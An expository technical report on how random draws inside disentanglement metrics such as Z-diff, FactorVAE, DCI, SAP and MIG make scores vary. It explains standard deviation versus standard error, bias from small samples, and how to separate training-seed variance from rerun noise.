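# Reporting variance in stochastic evaluation metrics for learned representations

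## Why one representation can receive several scores

Representation learning trains machine learning models to turn raw data, such as images, sound or text, into lists of numbers that other programs can use more easily. The list a trained model produces for an input is called the input's representation, or code, and each entry in the list is a code dimension. Researchers compare representations with metrics, which are programs that take in the codes and known facts about the data and return a score, usually between 0 and 1. Many metrics draw random numbers as they run, so running one twice on the same trained model can give two different scores. A published difference between two models may be no larger than the difference between two runs on one of them.

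### Factors and disentanglement

A metric scores a representation against factors, which are known properties of the data. In *3D Shapes Dataset*, Burgess and Kim generated 480,000 images of simple solid objects, one for each combination of values of six factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation.

This example uses only two of these factors, the object's colour and its size. Colour is 0 for red and 0.6 for blue, and size is 0.2 for small and 0.8 for large. Here are the codes of three images under two invented representations.

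| Image | Representation A | Representation B |
|---|---|---|
| small red cube | (0.0, 0.2) | (0.1, −0.1) |
| large red cube | (0.0, 0.8) | (0.4, −0.4) |
| small blue cube | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2) |

In A, the first code dimension holds colour and the second holds size. Enlarging the red cube changes only the second number, and repainting the small cube changes only the first. A representation is disentangled when, as in A, each factor has its own code dimensions. B is entangled, because either change alters both numbers. B still contains the same information, since adding its two numbers gives the colour and subtracting the second from the first gives the size.

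Beyond this intuition, no formal definition of disentanglement is widely accepted, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of the metrics, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) distinguish three properties. A representation is modular if each factor affects its own part of the code, which no other factor affects. It is compact if each factor takes up as few dimensions as possible, ideally one. It is explicit if one can recover the value of every factor from the code. Representation B is perfectly explicit but neither modular nor compact.

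Metrics differ in which of these properties raise their scores, and that alone can produce very different results. An angle stored as its sine and cosine is modular but not compact. When Carbonneau and colleagues constructed such a representation, the Z-diff metric returned 1.0 and the mutual information gap returned 0.0. More runs would not bring those scores together, because the two metrics measure different things. Randomness causes a separate kind of disagreement, between runs of the same metric.

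### A score as an estimate

Suppose a simplified metric runs 100 trials. Each trial picks a factor at random, such as colour, gathers a few dozen images that share one colour, and checks which code dimension varies least across them. The trial succeeds if that dimension is the one that belongs to colour, and the score is the share of trials that succeed. Representation A would pass nearly every trial. A real trained model usually mixes its factors a little and has some noise in its codes, so the outcome of a trial depends on which images were drawn.

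If such a model would succeed in 80% of trials over a very long series, a run of 100 trials will rarely score exactly 0.80. Scores from such runs scatter around 0.80 with a binomial standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. About four in ten pairs of runs would differ by 0.05 or more, even though the model, data and metric are the same.

The expected value of the score, 0.80, is its average over all the draws the metric could have made. A single score estimates that value, with a spread, or typical deviation, of 0.04. The score can also be wrong because of bias, which is the gap between its expected value and the quantity we want to know.

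Carbonneau and colleagues found a clear bias in Z-max Variance, a metric that needs groups of data points that agree on every factor except one. They built a representation that copied eight factors exactly into eight code dimensions, so the right score was 1, and supplied 20,000 data points with each factor cut into ten bins. Seven factors with ten bins each allow ten million combinations, so nearly every group was empty and most of the rest had a single member. The score, averaged over 100 random seeds, was still below 1 for the perfect representation and above 0 for pure noise, because averaging reduces the spread between seeds but not the bias.

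They could see this bias only because they had built the representation themselves and knew what the score should be. Nobody knows this for a trained model, so repeated runs show how much the scores vary but not whether they center on the right value.

Researchers in other areas of machine learning view their scores the same way. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treat any benchmark score as one realisation of a random variable, partly because the dataset is a random sample from a larger population. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, apply the idea to the search for circuits, the parts of a language model that carry out a particular behaviour. They describe the target as an average over a population of inputs, which researchers must estimate from a finite dataset.

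### Mean, standard deviation and standard error

Three quantities summarise a set of repeated scores. For n scores x₁, x₂, …, xₙ they are:

mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

standard deviation (SD) = √[ Σ (xᵢ − mean)² / (n − 1) ]

standard error of the mean (SE) = SD / √n

Suppose five runs of the invented metric return 0.79, 0.84, 0.81, 0.77 and 0.84. Their mean is 0.81. The differences from the mean are −0.02, 0.03, 0, −0.04 and 0.03, and their squares add up to 0.0038. Dividing this sum by four and taking the square root gives an SD of 0.031. Dividing the SD by √5 gives an SE of 0.014.

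The SD describes the spread of single scores, so a sixth run would typically land about 0.03 from the expected value. The SE describes the spread of the mean. If someone repeated the batch of five many times, the batch means would scatter by roughly 0.014. Going from five runs to twenty would roughly halve the SE if the runs are independent. It would not shrink the SD, but it would make the estimate of the SD more precise. An estimate from five runs is rather imprecise. In this example the true SD is 0.04, and the estimate from the five scores is nearly a quarter too low.

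Both numbers can follow a "±" sign, so it is worth labeling them. The same five runs can be reported here as 0.81 ± 0.031 or 0.81 ± 0.014, and the second looks more than twice as precise.

The SD uses the divisor n − 1 to correct for scores lying closer to their own mean than to the unknown expected value. Wang (2025) divides by n instead in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a study of how much language models' test scores fluctuate. The choice hardly matters with hundreds of test questions, but with five reruns dividing by n lowers the SD from 0.031 to 0.028, so the divisor is worth stating.

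### Four sources of variation

In the example only the metric's own draws changed between runs. Two laboratories that both score "the same method" will often have changed a good deal more than that. It helps to keep four sources apart:

- Each metric rerun makes new random draws inside the metric, so the score of one fixed representation moves.
- The metric can draw only from a finite evaluation pool, the labelled data at hand, and another pool of the same size and kind would have given a somewhat different score.
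- The training seed fixes the randomness of one training run, and a new seed gives a new representation from the same method.
- The choice of dataset matters because a method may separate the factors well in one collection of images and badly in another.

Locatello and colleagues computed their disentanglement scores twice. With 10,000 examples, the two runs ranked the trained models in much the same order, but with 100 examples the rankings were markedly less stable. The agreement at 10,000 examples is reassuring for a study of thousands of models that range from poor to good. It is less reassuring for someone comparing two models of nearly equal quality, because models with similar scores can swap places between runs while the overall ranking stays stable.

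The second source is easier to overlook because it remains even when a rerun gives exactly the same score. Wang gives the example of two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, each always in the same way. One gets 50 right and the other 52, however often the test is repeated. On a fresh set of 100 questions of the same kind, a model's count would typically shift by about five, so a lead of two means very little. 3D Shapes is unusual because it contains every possible combination of its factors. A metric that is free to draw on all 480,000 images therefore has the whole population as its pool, which is not possible with a set of photographs or a body of text.

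Sparse autoencoders provide a recent example of the third source. These tools re-describe a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at any one time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained several on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. In one case, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% of the features were common to the different seeds. A score for one of these autoencoders therefore measures only one outcome of a rather variable training process.

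Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models on eight datasets and found that no method consistently outperformed the others. Good hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, carried over reliably only between one dataset of simple shapes and a coloured version of it.

Bouthillier and colleagues divide the sources of variance more finely, separating the starting weights, the order of the training data, random changes to the training examples and the hyperparameter search, among others. Most of these fall under what this report calls the training seed. Their list does not include random draws inside the metric. Ordinary classification accuracy involves no such draws, since a fixed model gets the same accuracy on a fixed test set every time. Stochastic metrics for representations add this source of noise, which the older literature on benchmarks had little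 reason to discuss.

### The advice to run the metric again

In a review released in 2020 and revised in 2022, Carbonneau and colleagues write that metrics "should be run several times on the same representation" and that researchers should report the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They add that several runs let researchers test differences for statistical significance, which should be standard practice when comparing solutions.

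One representation can receive several scores for three reasons. Some metrics sample subsets of the data in which certain factors stay constant, and base the score on those subsets. Others train a predictor to recover the factors from the codes, and split off validation data to tune it. The third reason applies to any metric. When a dataset is large, people score only a sample of it to save time, so even a deterministic calculation returns a different number for each sample.

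All three concern how the metric uses the data it has. The instruction to rerun "on the same representation" rules out the training seed. The amount of available data comes up separately, in a warning that scores from two of the metrics, computed on 10,000 points, most likely lie within 0.03 of the true score. An error of 0.03 is as large as the SD in the worked example above, and rerunning a metric on the same 10,000 points may not reveal all of it.

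This makes the recommendation only a sensible starting point, since it does not give a number of runs or name a test. Audits have since measured the problem in language-model interpretability. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same fixed autoencoder five times on each of several benchmarks. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that random draws, the choice of text and other details of the scoring procedure together changed scores more than the design of the autoencoder did.

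The significance test raises a harder problem. Suppose a second method, trained once, produces a representation that averages 0.84 over five runs, against 0.81 for the first, with the same SD of 0.031. The standard error of the difference is about 0.02, so a gap of 0.03 is not statistically significant. If each representation is instead scored 100 times and the means and SDs stay the same, the standard error falls to about 0.004 and the gap becomes highly significant. The extra runs are easy to do, and they show that these two trained models have different expected scores on this pool of data. But each method has still produced only one model, and a new training seed might reverse the order. Before choosing a test or the number of runs, one therefore has to decide what claim the repeated runs can support.

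## How the metrics draw their random samples

The random samples redrawn in a rerun depend on the metric. In Carbonneau and colleagues' terms, intervention-based metrics sample subsets with fixed factors, and predictor-based metrics train a predictor. A third family, the information-based metrics, estimates how much each code dimension reveals about each factor. Unless otherwise noted, the settings below come from disentanglement_lib, a software library that Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) released with *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the first version of their large study.

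One draw can happen before the metric starts. Most models in this literature are variational autoencoders, which assign each image a bell-shaped distribution of codes. The library uses the mean of that distribution, so an image always has the same code. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, computed their metric on codes sampled from the distribution, and so did Kim, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Relevance Factor VAE*. With sampled codes, the score can change between runs even if the images are the same.

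### Z-diff

Z-diff, or the BetaVAE metric, tests whether a simple classifier can tell from the differences between codes which factor two images have in common. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, set out the procedure roughly as follows (the numbers are the library's):

1. Choose a factor at random, such as colour.
2. Draw 64 pairs of images. The two images in a pair share their colour, and all other factors vary freely.
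3. For each pair and each code dimension, take the absolute difference between the two codes.
4. Average the differences over the 64 pairs. This gives one number per code dimension, and together they form one data point with the label "colour".
5. Repeat until there are 10,000 data points, and fit a linear classifier that predicts the label.
6. Make 5,000 new data points in the same way. The score is the share that the classifier labels correctly.

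In representation A from the previous section, with small and large objects equally common, pairs that share a colour differ by exactly 0 in the first dimension. In the second, half the pairs differ by 0.6, so the average difference is about 0.30, with an SD of 0.04 across sets of 64 pairs. For pairs that share a size, the two averages are swapped. The classifier can easily separate (0, 0.30) from (0.30, 0) despite the random variation in the averages. That variation starts to matter when a model mixes its factors and the two kinds of data point overlap.

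Steps 1 and 2 contain the random draws, and a full run repeats them 15,000 times. Descriptions of the metric differ slightly in a way that affects how well the noise averages out. Sepliarskaia and colleagues require only that the two members of a pair have the same value for the chosen factor, so the value can vary between pairs. In Chen and colleagues' formula, all the pairs behind a data point share one value, such as blue. That single draw affects every difference, so adding pairs does not average out its noise.

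Fitting the classifier can also add noise. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) scored one trained model with ten random seeds while varying the settings. They fitted the classifier by gradient descent, which improves the weights in many small steps on random batches, and the mean score kept rising as they allowed more steps. Using more than 800 test points did not seem to reduce the variance further. Extra test points remove only the noise in the final count, so the remaining variance presumably came from training the classifier. They suggest a less noisy solver, and the library uses an off-the-shelf logistic regression.

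### Z-min Variance

Kim and Mnih also found a trained model that scored 100% on Z-diff (with shape excluded) even though it did not encode orientation. They proposed Z-min Variance, also called the FactorVAE metric, as a replacement. It uses no pairs and replaces the linear classifier with a vote count.

The library first encodes 10,000 random images and computes the variance of each code dimension. It drops any dimension with a variance below 0.05 as unused. For each vote, it draws 64 images that share one value of a randomly chosen factor. It computes the variance of every remaining dimension within this subset and divides it by that dimension's overall variance. The dimension with the smallest ratio gets the vote.

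Here is one such round, with invented codes and only five images. The chosen factor is colour, and its random value is blue.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue image 1 | 2.7 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| Blue image 2 | 3.3 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Blue image 3 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Blue image 4 | 2.7 | −1.1 | 0.2 |
| Blue image 5 | 3.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Variance in the subset | 0.080 | 1.210 | 0.055 |
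| Variance in all the data | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Ratio | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.92 |

The program picks dimension 1 and records the vote "dimension 1, colour". Without the division, it would have picked dimension 3 merely because all of that dimension's values are small.

Suppose dimension 2 encodes size, with small objects near −1 and large ones near 1. In a subset of five, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all the objects have the same size. Dimension 2 would then vary only through noise, giving a ratio of around 0.01, and the vote would probably go to dimension 2 instead of dimension 1. With 64 images, this practically never happens. The subset size therefore affects how often the vote is right on average, as well as how much the score varies.

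After the training votes, the program counts for each dimension j how often it won while factor k was fixed. If V(j, k) is that count, the classifier assigns dimension j to the factor with the largest count:

C(j) = the k that maximises V(j, k)

The score is the share of new votes in which the winning dimension is assigned to the factor that was fixed. If dimension 1 won 240 times with colour fixed and 30 times with size fixed, it is assigned to colour, and any new vote it wins with size fixed counts as an error.

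Scoring the table on new votes matters because reusing the votes that built it inflates the score, since each dimension's largest count is partly luck. For pure noise with ten code dimensions and five factors, reusing 800 votes would give a score of about 0.26 instead of the 0.20 expected from guessing. With 10,000 votes, the score would be about 0.22.

Settings differ between papers. Kim and Mnih used subsets of 100 images and 800 votes, although a formula in the same paragraph of their appendix has 500. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) used subsets of 200 images, 5,000 images to estimate the overall variances, and 800 votes each for training and testing. The library uses 10,000 training votes and 5,000 test votes.

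### The noise of the final count

If the vote table is fixed and assigns the right factor with probability p = 0.8, the score over N test votes has the binomial SD from the previous section, √[p(1 − p) / N]. This SD is 0.014 for 800 test votes and 0.006 for 5,000.

This figure covers the factors, values and images drawn for the test votes. It leaves out the draws that came earlier. A rerun also collects new training votes and a new sample for the overall variances, so p itself can change from run to run. The full variance has two parts:

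variance of the score = average of p(1 − p) / N + variance of p

More test votes shrink only the first part. New training votes probably add little to the second, because they can reassign a dimension only when two factors are nearly tied for it, and either assignment then gives almost the same accuracy. The cut-off at 0.05 may matter more. With 10,000 images, the estimated variance of a dimension with a bell-shaped distribution has a relative error of about 1.4%, so a dimension whose true variance is within about 0.001 of the cut-off may be included in one run and excluded from the next. When it is excluded, its votes go to another dimension and p can jump.

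The binomial figure also takes the evaluation pool as given, however many votes there are.

### Z-max Variance

Kim, Wang and colleagues reversed how the subsets are built. Their metric, Z-max Variance, fixes every factor except one, and the vote goes to the dimension with the highest variance. The metric randomly draws the free factor, the values of the fixed factors, and the images that match those values.

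Few images match the fixed values. The paper's 3D-Faces dataset, for example, has 50 people, 21 horizontal angles, 11 vertical angles and 11 lighting directions, so fixing the person and both angles leaves only 11 different images, one for each lighting direction. A subset of 100 draws must repeat them, so larger subsets soon stop helping, and the useful way to reduce the noise is to take more votes with new combinations of fixed values. In a sparse pool, this scarcity also causes the bias described in the previous section.

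Kim, Wang and colleagues computed both metrics ten times with 800 votes and reported the standard deviations, which can be compared with the binomial formula's predictions. For Z-max Variance on Sprites, a dataset with five factors, three models scored 76.8%, 77.6% and 79.1%, with SDs of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points, against a prediction of 1.4 to 1.5. For Z-min Variance, three models scored 80.2%, 80.8% and 82.0%, with SDs of only 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0, against a prediction of about 1.4. An SD from ten runs is uncertain by roughly a quarter, which could explain the 1.0 but hardly the 0.3.

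One possible explanation is that the program visited every factor equally often instead of choosing factors at random. The variance would then depend on the accuracy within each factor. A model that always identifies four of five factors and always misses the fifth would score exactly 80% on every run. It is therefore worth stating both the number of votes and whether the program picks factors at random or in rotation.

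### The Interventional Robustness Score

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, wanted a score that reacts to rare but large failures. The Interventional Robustness Score (IRS) holds some target factors constant, changes the others, and measures how far the code moves in the worst case. In the general form, I is the set of target factors, J the set of nuisance factors and L the set of code dimensions under test:

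IRS(L | I, J) = 1 − EMPIDA(L | I, J) / EMPIDA(L | no factors fixed, all factors changed)

EMPIDA stands for expected maximal post-interventional disagreement. For each setting of the target factors, one holds them fixed and finds the largest distance between the average code and the average code after any change in the nuisance factors. EMPIDA is the average of these largest distances, weighted by how often each setting occurs.

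The calculation is simpler when a dataset contains every combination of factors exactly once. To test dimension l against colour, the metric computes the average code of all the blue images in dimension l and finds the distance from that average to the furthest blue image. It does the same for every other colour and averages the distances. It then divides this average by the largest distance of any image from the overall average, and subtracts the result from 1. The score of dimension l is the highest value across all factors.

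The original algorithm has no random step because it goes through every combination in the dataset. Carbonneau and colleagues describe a version that repeatedly samples sets and reports the largest distance observed. The original's result also depends on chance when it is run on a random subsample. In both cases the result is a maximum over what was drawn, so adding to the draw can raise it but not lower it.

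Suppose a code dimension carries no information about colour and its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its true average is 0.5 and the largest possible distance from that average is also 0.5, so the correct score is 1 − 0.5 / 0.5 = 0. If we draw n distances for a single colour, the largest is, on average, 0.5 × n / (n + 1). If the average and the denominator are held at their true values, the expected score is 1 / (n + 1).

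| Distances drawn | Average of the largest | Expected score | SD of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.450 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Using more distances reduces the spread and moves the expected score towards 0. Averaging a hundred runs of nine distances would produce a precise but wrong estimate of 0.10.

In practice, the denominator is also a maximum over the sample, but it is taken over all the colours at once, so it gets closer to its true value. The numerator falls short by more, so a small sample tends to make the IRS too high. In the extreme case of one image per colour, each image is its own average, so every distance in the numerator is 0 and any representation, even pure noise, scores 1. Suter and colleagues warn that small datasets need special care, and point out that wider bins for continuous factors put more images in each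 group but make the score less sensitive.

### DCI

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores instead of one: disentanglement (D), completeness (C) and informativeness. These scores correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness in the previous section. A predictor is trained to estimate each factor from the whole code, and the scores come from inspecting the trained predictor.

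Let R(i, j) be the importance of code dimension j for predicting factor i. With lasso, a linear regression whose penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero, the importance is the size of the weight. With a random forest, an average of many decision trees, it is the amount by which splits on that dimension improve the predictions. For M factors and d code dimensions, the formulas are:

pᵢⱼ = R(i, j) / (sum of R over all dimensions for factor i)

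Cᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_d pᵢⱼ

qᵢⱼ = R(i, j) / (sum of R over all factors for dimension j)

Dⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ qᵢⱼ log_M qᵢⱼ

C is the plain average of the Cᵢ. D is the average of the Dⱼ weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance. Both sums are negative entropies, so a score is 1 when all the importance is in a single entry and 0 when it is spread evenly.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues use an example with two factors and two dimensions to show that D can be high when one of the dimensions carries almost no information about either factor. Dimension 1 has importance 1 for the first factor and 0 for the second. Dimension 2 has importances of 0.01 and 0.09. This gives D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0.53, with weights of 0.91 and 0.09, so D = 0.957. The example also shows how noise in the estimated importances affects D. If another run estimates 0.03 instead of 0.01, D falls to 0.913, although the change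 is small relative to the largest importance.

The importances can change between runs, partly because the library draws a new random sample of 10,000 data points for training and 5,000 for testing. If the analyst tunes the predictor, the program also splits the training data at random and picks the setting that does best on the held-out part. If two settings are nearly tied, the choice depends on the split. The scores can then jump, because a stronger lasso penalty sets more small weights to zero, which tends to raise both D and C. Once the data and the penalty are fixed, lasso itself adds practically no randomness.

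In a random forest, each tree usually trains on a random resample of the data, and each split considers a random selection of code dimensions. Suter and colleagues used 50 trees and let each split consider only one randomly chosen dimension, so that moderately useful dimensions would sometimes be used. With more trees, the importances vary less between runs. The library instead uses gradient-boosted trees, which with default settings consider every data point and every dimension, so nearly all of its variation between reruns should come from the draw of the data.

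Reducing the variance of the importance estimates also changes the expected score. Suppose a dimension is equally important for two factors, so that its correct D is 0. If half the runs estimate the shares as 0.4 and 0.6 and the other half as 0.6 and 0.4, the estimates average to the correct shares, but every run gives a D of 0.03 because an error in either direction raises D.

Informativeness is the prediction error on test data. Carbonneau and colleagues rescale it to 1 − 6 × MSE, where MSE is the mean squared error, because two independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have an expected squared difference of 1/6. For a trained predictor, more test points reduce the spread of this score but don't change its average, except near 0. The exception arises because they replace negative scores with 0, which raises the average for an uninformative representation slightly above 0.

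Carbonneau and colleagues consider DCI with a random forest the best all-round metric, but it was by far the slowest they tested. They warn that an untuned forest can overfit, which makes explicitness look too high and the other two scores too low. Avoiding a random step is therefore not a good reason to skip the tuning.

### SAP and the explicitness score

The Separated Attribute Predictability score (SAP) predicts each factor from one code dimension at a time. If S(i, j) is the accuracy for factor i and dimension j, then

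SAP = average over factors of (highest S(i, j) − second-highest S(i, j))

For continuous factors, S is the R² of a linear regression, which is the share of the factor's variance that the dimension explains. The library uses a linear classifier, again with 10,000 training and 5,000 test points. The random draw of these points is the main source of noise.

The gap cannot be negative, so it is biased upward when two dimensions hold the same factor equally well. The correct gap is then 0, but in any sample one dimension will look slightly better. If each S has an independent, normally distributed error with an SD of 0.01, the gap averages 0.011. Larger samples reduce this bias, but repeating runs at the same sample size does not.

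The explicitness score uses a logistic regression, trained on the whole code, for each value of each factor. It is the average of the classifiers' areas under the ROC curve, where each area is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, so one rescales the average to run from 0 to 1. With eight factors in ten bins each, Carbonneau and colleagues needed 80 classifiers, and the optimiser did not find the best solution for all of them. The noise comes from the data sample, any train and test split, and the fitting.

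### The mutual information gap

The mutual information I(z; v) between a code dimension z and a factor v is the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about v. The uncertainty itself is the entropy H(v). For each factor, the mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two most informative dimensions:

MIG = average over factors of [highest I(z; v) − second-highest I(z; v)] / H(v)

To estimate I, the library sorts the values of each code dimension into 20 bins and counts how often each bin occurs together with each factor value:

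I(z; v) = Σ P(bin, value) × log [P(bin, value) / (P(bin) P(value))]

There is no classifier and no vote. With the mean codes, the same data and the same bins, the answer is always the same.

Subsampling can raise the MIG of the entangled representation B from the previous section. If we add a large blue cube with the code (0.7, −0.1) to the three cubes in that section's table, and all four are equally common, each dimension carries exactly half a bit about colour and half a bit about size, so both gaps and the MIG are 0. But a random draw of eight images might contain three small red cubes, one large red, two small blue and two large blue. In this sample, the first dimension carries 0.66 bits about colour and the second only 0.39. Size shows a similar gap, and the MIG is 0.27.

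Small samples can also lower a good score. By a standard approximation, the mutual information between two unrelated variables is overestimated by about (a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N) in natural-log units, where a and b are the numbers of bins and N is the sample size. For 20 code bins and a factor with 32 values, this excess is 0.9% of the factor's entropy at 10,000 points and 8.5% at 1,000. In a well-disentangled code, the bias raises the estimate for the second-best dimension but hardly changes the estimate for the best one, so the gap between them shrinks.

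The bin edges also depend on the sample. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) notes that the library spaces the 20 bins equally between the smallest and largest code value, so a single extreme value can widen all of them. For a bell-shaped dimension with an SD of 1, that range averages about 5.0 in a sample of 100 and 7.7 in a sample of 10,000, which makes each bin about 50% wider in the larger sample.

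Chen and colleagues call the MIG "unbiased", meaning that it does not depend on settings such as the subset size. They computed it with a full pass through the data, but later papers do not always do this. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) used the full dataset and 50 bins for one benchmark, but for dSprites (the Sprites images above) it used 20 bins and 10,000 samples, about 1.4% of the 737,280 images. With the codes held fixed, the full-dataset score can be reproduced exactly, whereas the dSprites score changes with the sample.

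### Draws, settings and effects

In the table below, "more draws" means a larger setting within one run. Numbers in brackets are the library's settings, except those for Z-max Variance, which come from Kim, Wang and colleagues.

| Metric | What is drawn | Settings that control the noise | What more draws change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-diff | Factor, image pairs, sometimes the classifier's training batches | Pairs per data point (64), training points (10,000), test points (5,000) | Test points: spread only. Pairs and training points: also the mean |
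| Z-min Variance | Factor, its value, images, sample for the overall variances | Images per subset (64), training votes (10,000), test votes (5,000), variance sample (10,000) | Test votes: spread only. The others: also the mean |
| Z-max Variance | Free factor, values of all the others, images | Images per subset (100), votes (800) | Separate test votes: spread only. Training votes and subset size: also the mean |
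| IRS | Subsample of the data, or the sets to compare | Data points or sets per factor value | Spread and mean |
| DCI | Data, validation split, resamples and dimensions inside a forest | Training points (10,000), test points (5,000), number of trees | Test points: spread of informativeness only, except near 0. Training points and trees: also the mean |
| SAP | Training and test data | Training points (10,000), test points (5,000) | Spread and mean |
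| Explicitness score | Data, any split, sometimes the optimiser's steps | Training and test points | Test points: mainly spread. Training points: also the mean |
| MIG | Subsample of the data, and the codes if they are sampled | Data points (10,000), with the number of bins (20) held fixed | Spread and mean |

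## What averaging repeated runs can and cannot remove

Averaging R independent reruns divides the rerun variance by R. Anything that is the same in every rerun stays in the average, however large R is. The benefit of rerunning therefore depends on how large the rerun noise is compared with other sources of variation, and on whether the mean should describe one trained model on the data at hand, the same model on new data, or the method that produced the model.

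### Training seeds and reruns

Suppose we train S models with the same method, each from its own training seed, and score each model R times. The score of model s in rerun r is

score(s, r) = μ + a(s) + e(s, r)

Here μ is the method mean, the average score over all the seeds and reruns we could have used. The training-seed effect a(s) is the expected score of model s minus μ. The rerun effect e(s, r) is what the metric's random draws add to the score of model s in rerun r. Both effects average zero, with standard deviations σ_train and σ_metric, and we assume all the effects are independent.

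Now average the R scores of one model. The rerun effects partly cancel, and their variance falls to σ²_metric/R. The term a(s) is the same number in all R scores, so it survives intact, and the model's average has variance σ²_train + σ²_metric/R. Averaging over S independent models divides all of this by S:

Var(mean) = σ²_train/S + σ²_metric/(SR)

The standard error (SE) is the square root of the variance of the mean. The table uses invented values, σ_train = 0.08 and σ_metric = 0.02. Only retraining experiments can supply a real value for σ_train.

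| Seeds (S) | Reruns per model (R) | Scores in total | SE of the method mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.080 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.012 |

Adding forty-five reruns of the same five models hardly changes the SE, while adding five models cuts it by almost a third. Scoring a single model fifty times gives an SE of 0.02/√50 ≈ 0.003, which is correct for that model's expected score but 28 times too small for the method.

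Altman and Krzywinski (2015), in *Sources of Variation*, use the example of an experiment with mice, cells within each mouse, and repeated measurements of each cell. Their general rule is to divide the variance of each source by the number of times the experiment samples that source independently. With variances of 1 for mice, 4 for cells and 0.25 for measurements, measuring one cell ten times instead of once lowers the total variance only from 5.25 to 5.03. Blainey, Krzywinski and Altman (2014), in *Replication*, calculate an effective sample size, the number of fully independent measurements that would give an equally precise mean. In their simulation, 48 measurements had an effective sample size between about 2 and 48, depending on how many animals they came from. By the same calculation, the fifty scores from five models in the table have an effective sample size of 5.3.

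The correct standard error, 0.036, comes from averaging each model's reruns, taking the SD of the five averages, and dividing by √5. An easy mistake is to pool those fifty scores and divide their SD by √50, which typically gives about 0.011, less than a third of the correct value.

Reruns are more useful when the metric is noisier than the training. If we swap the two values, so that σ_train = 0.02 and σ_metric = 0.08, increasing the reruns per model from one to ten lowers the SE for five models from 0.037 to 0.014. Doubling the number of models instead, with one rerun each, would lower it only to 0.026.

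Nobody needs reruns merely to get a valid SE for the method mean. With one score per model, the SD of the S scores already includes both sources, and dividing it by √S gives the right answer. Reruns are necessary for telling the sources apart. With at least two per model, we can estimate σ²_metric from the spread within models and then

estimate of σ²_train = variance of the model averages − (estimate of σ²_metric)/R

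With few seeds the result can be negative, which usually means that σ_train is too small for the experiment to detect.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks in which language models grade the answers, used three runs because a single run cannot separate rerun noise from the interactions between systems, test items and graders. It also gives a second example of the general rule. Adding test items does not reduce a grader's tendency to favour a particular system, and only adding graders averages it out.

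### A finite evaluation pool

The nested formula takes the evaluation pool for granted. To see what the pool contributes, consider a metric that is a simple average. Each of the N items in the pool has a value, such as 1 if a classifier labels it correctly and 0 if not, and the metric averages n items drawn without replacement. If s is the SD of the values in the pool, the variance between reruns is

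rerun variance = (1 − n/N) × s²/n

The second factor is the usual variance of a mean. The first, the finite population correction, appears because the draws are not quite independent. Once the metric has drawn an item with a high value, it cannot draw it again, so the remaining items are slightly lower on average. The proof in the University of British Columbia's *Sampling from Finite Populations* adds up these small negative covariances. (It divides by N when defining the variance and so has N − 1 in the correction. The two versions agree.)

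With s = 0.5, N = 10,000 and n = 1,000, the rerun variance is 0.9 × 0.25/1,000 = 0.000225, and the rerun SD is 0.015. If the metric uses all 10,000 items, the correction factor 1 − n/N is zero, so the rerun SD is also zero.

But the 10,000 items are usually themselves a sample, so as an estimate for the wider population the full-pool score still has an SE of s/√N = 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005. For the mean of R separate subsamples, the variance about the wider population has two parts:

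total variance = (1 − n/N) × s²/(nR) + s²/N

| Procedure | Rerun part of the SE | Pool part of the SE | Total SE for the wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run on 1,000 items | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.0158 |
| 9 runs on 1,000 items | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0071 |
| 100 runs on 1,000 items | 0.0015 | 0.005 | 0.0052 |
| 1 run on all 10,000 items | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0050 |

After nine runs the two parts are equal, and beyond that the pool's part is larger. The last row also shows that one run on the whole pool is better than a hundred runs on a tenth of it, and takes a tenth of the work. When it is feasible to compute a metric on the whole pool, there is little reason to subsample repeatedly.

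A rerun SD of zero therefore means only that the program repeated the same calculation. The score can still be off because of an unlucky pool, an unlucky training seed or a biased metric. A zero SD can also hide rerun noise if someone has fixed the random seed inside the metric, because the program then draws the same 1,000 items every time and returns the same score, although another seed would typically change it by 0.015.

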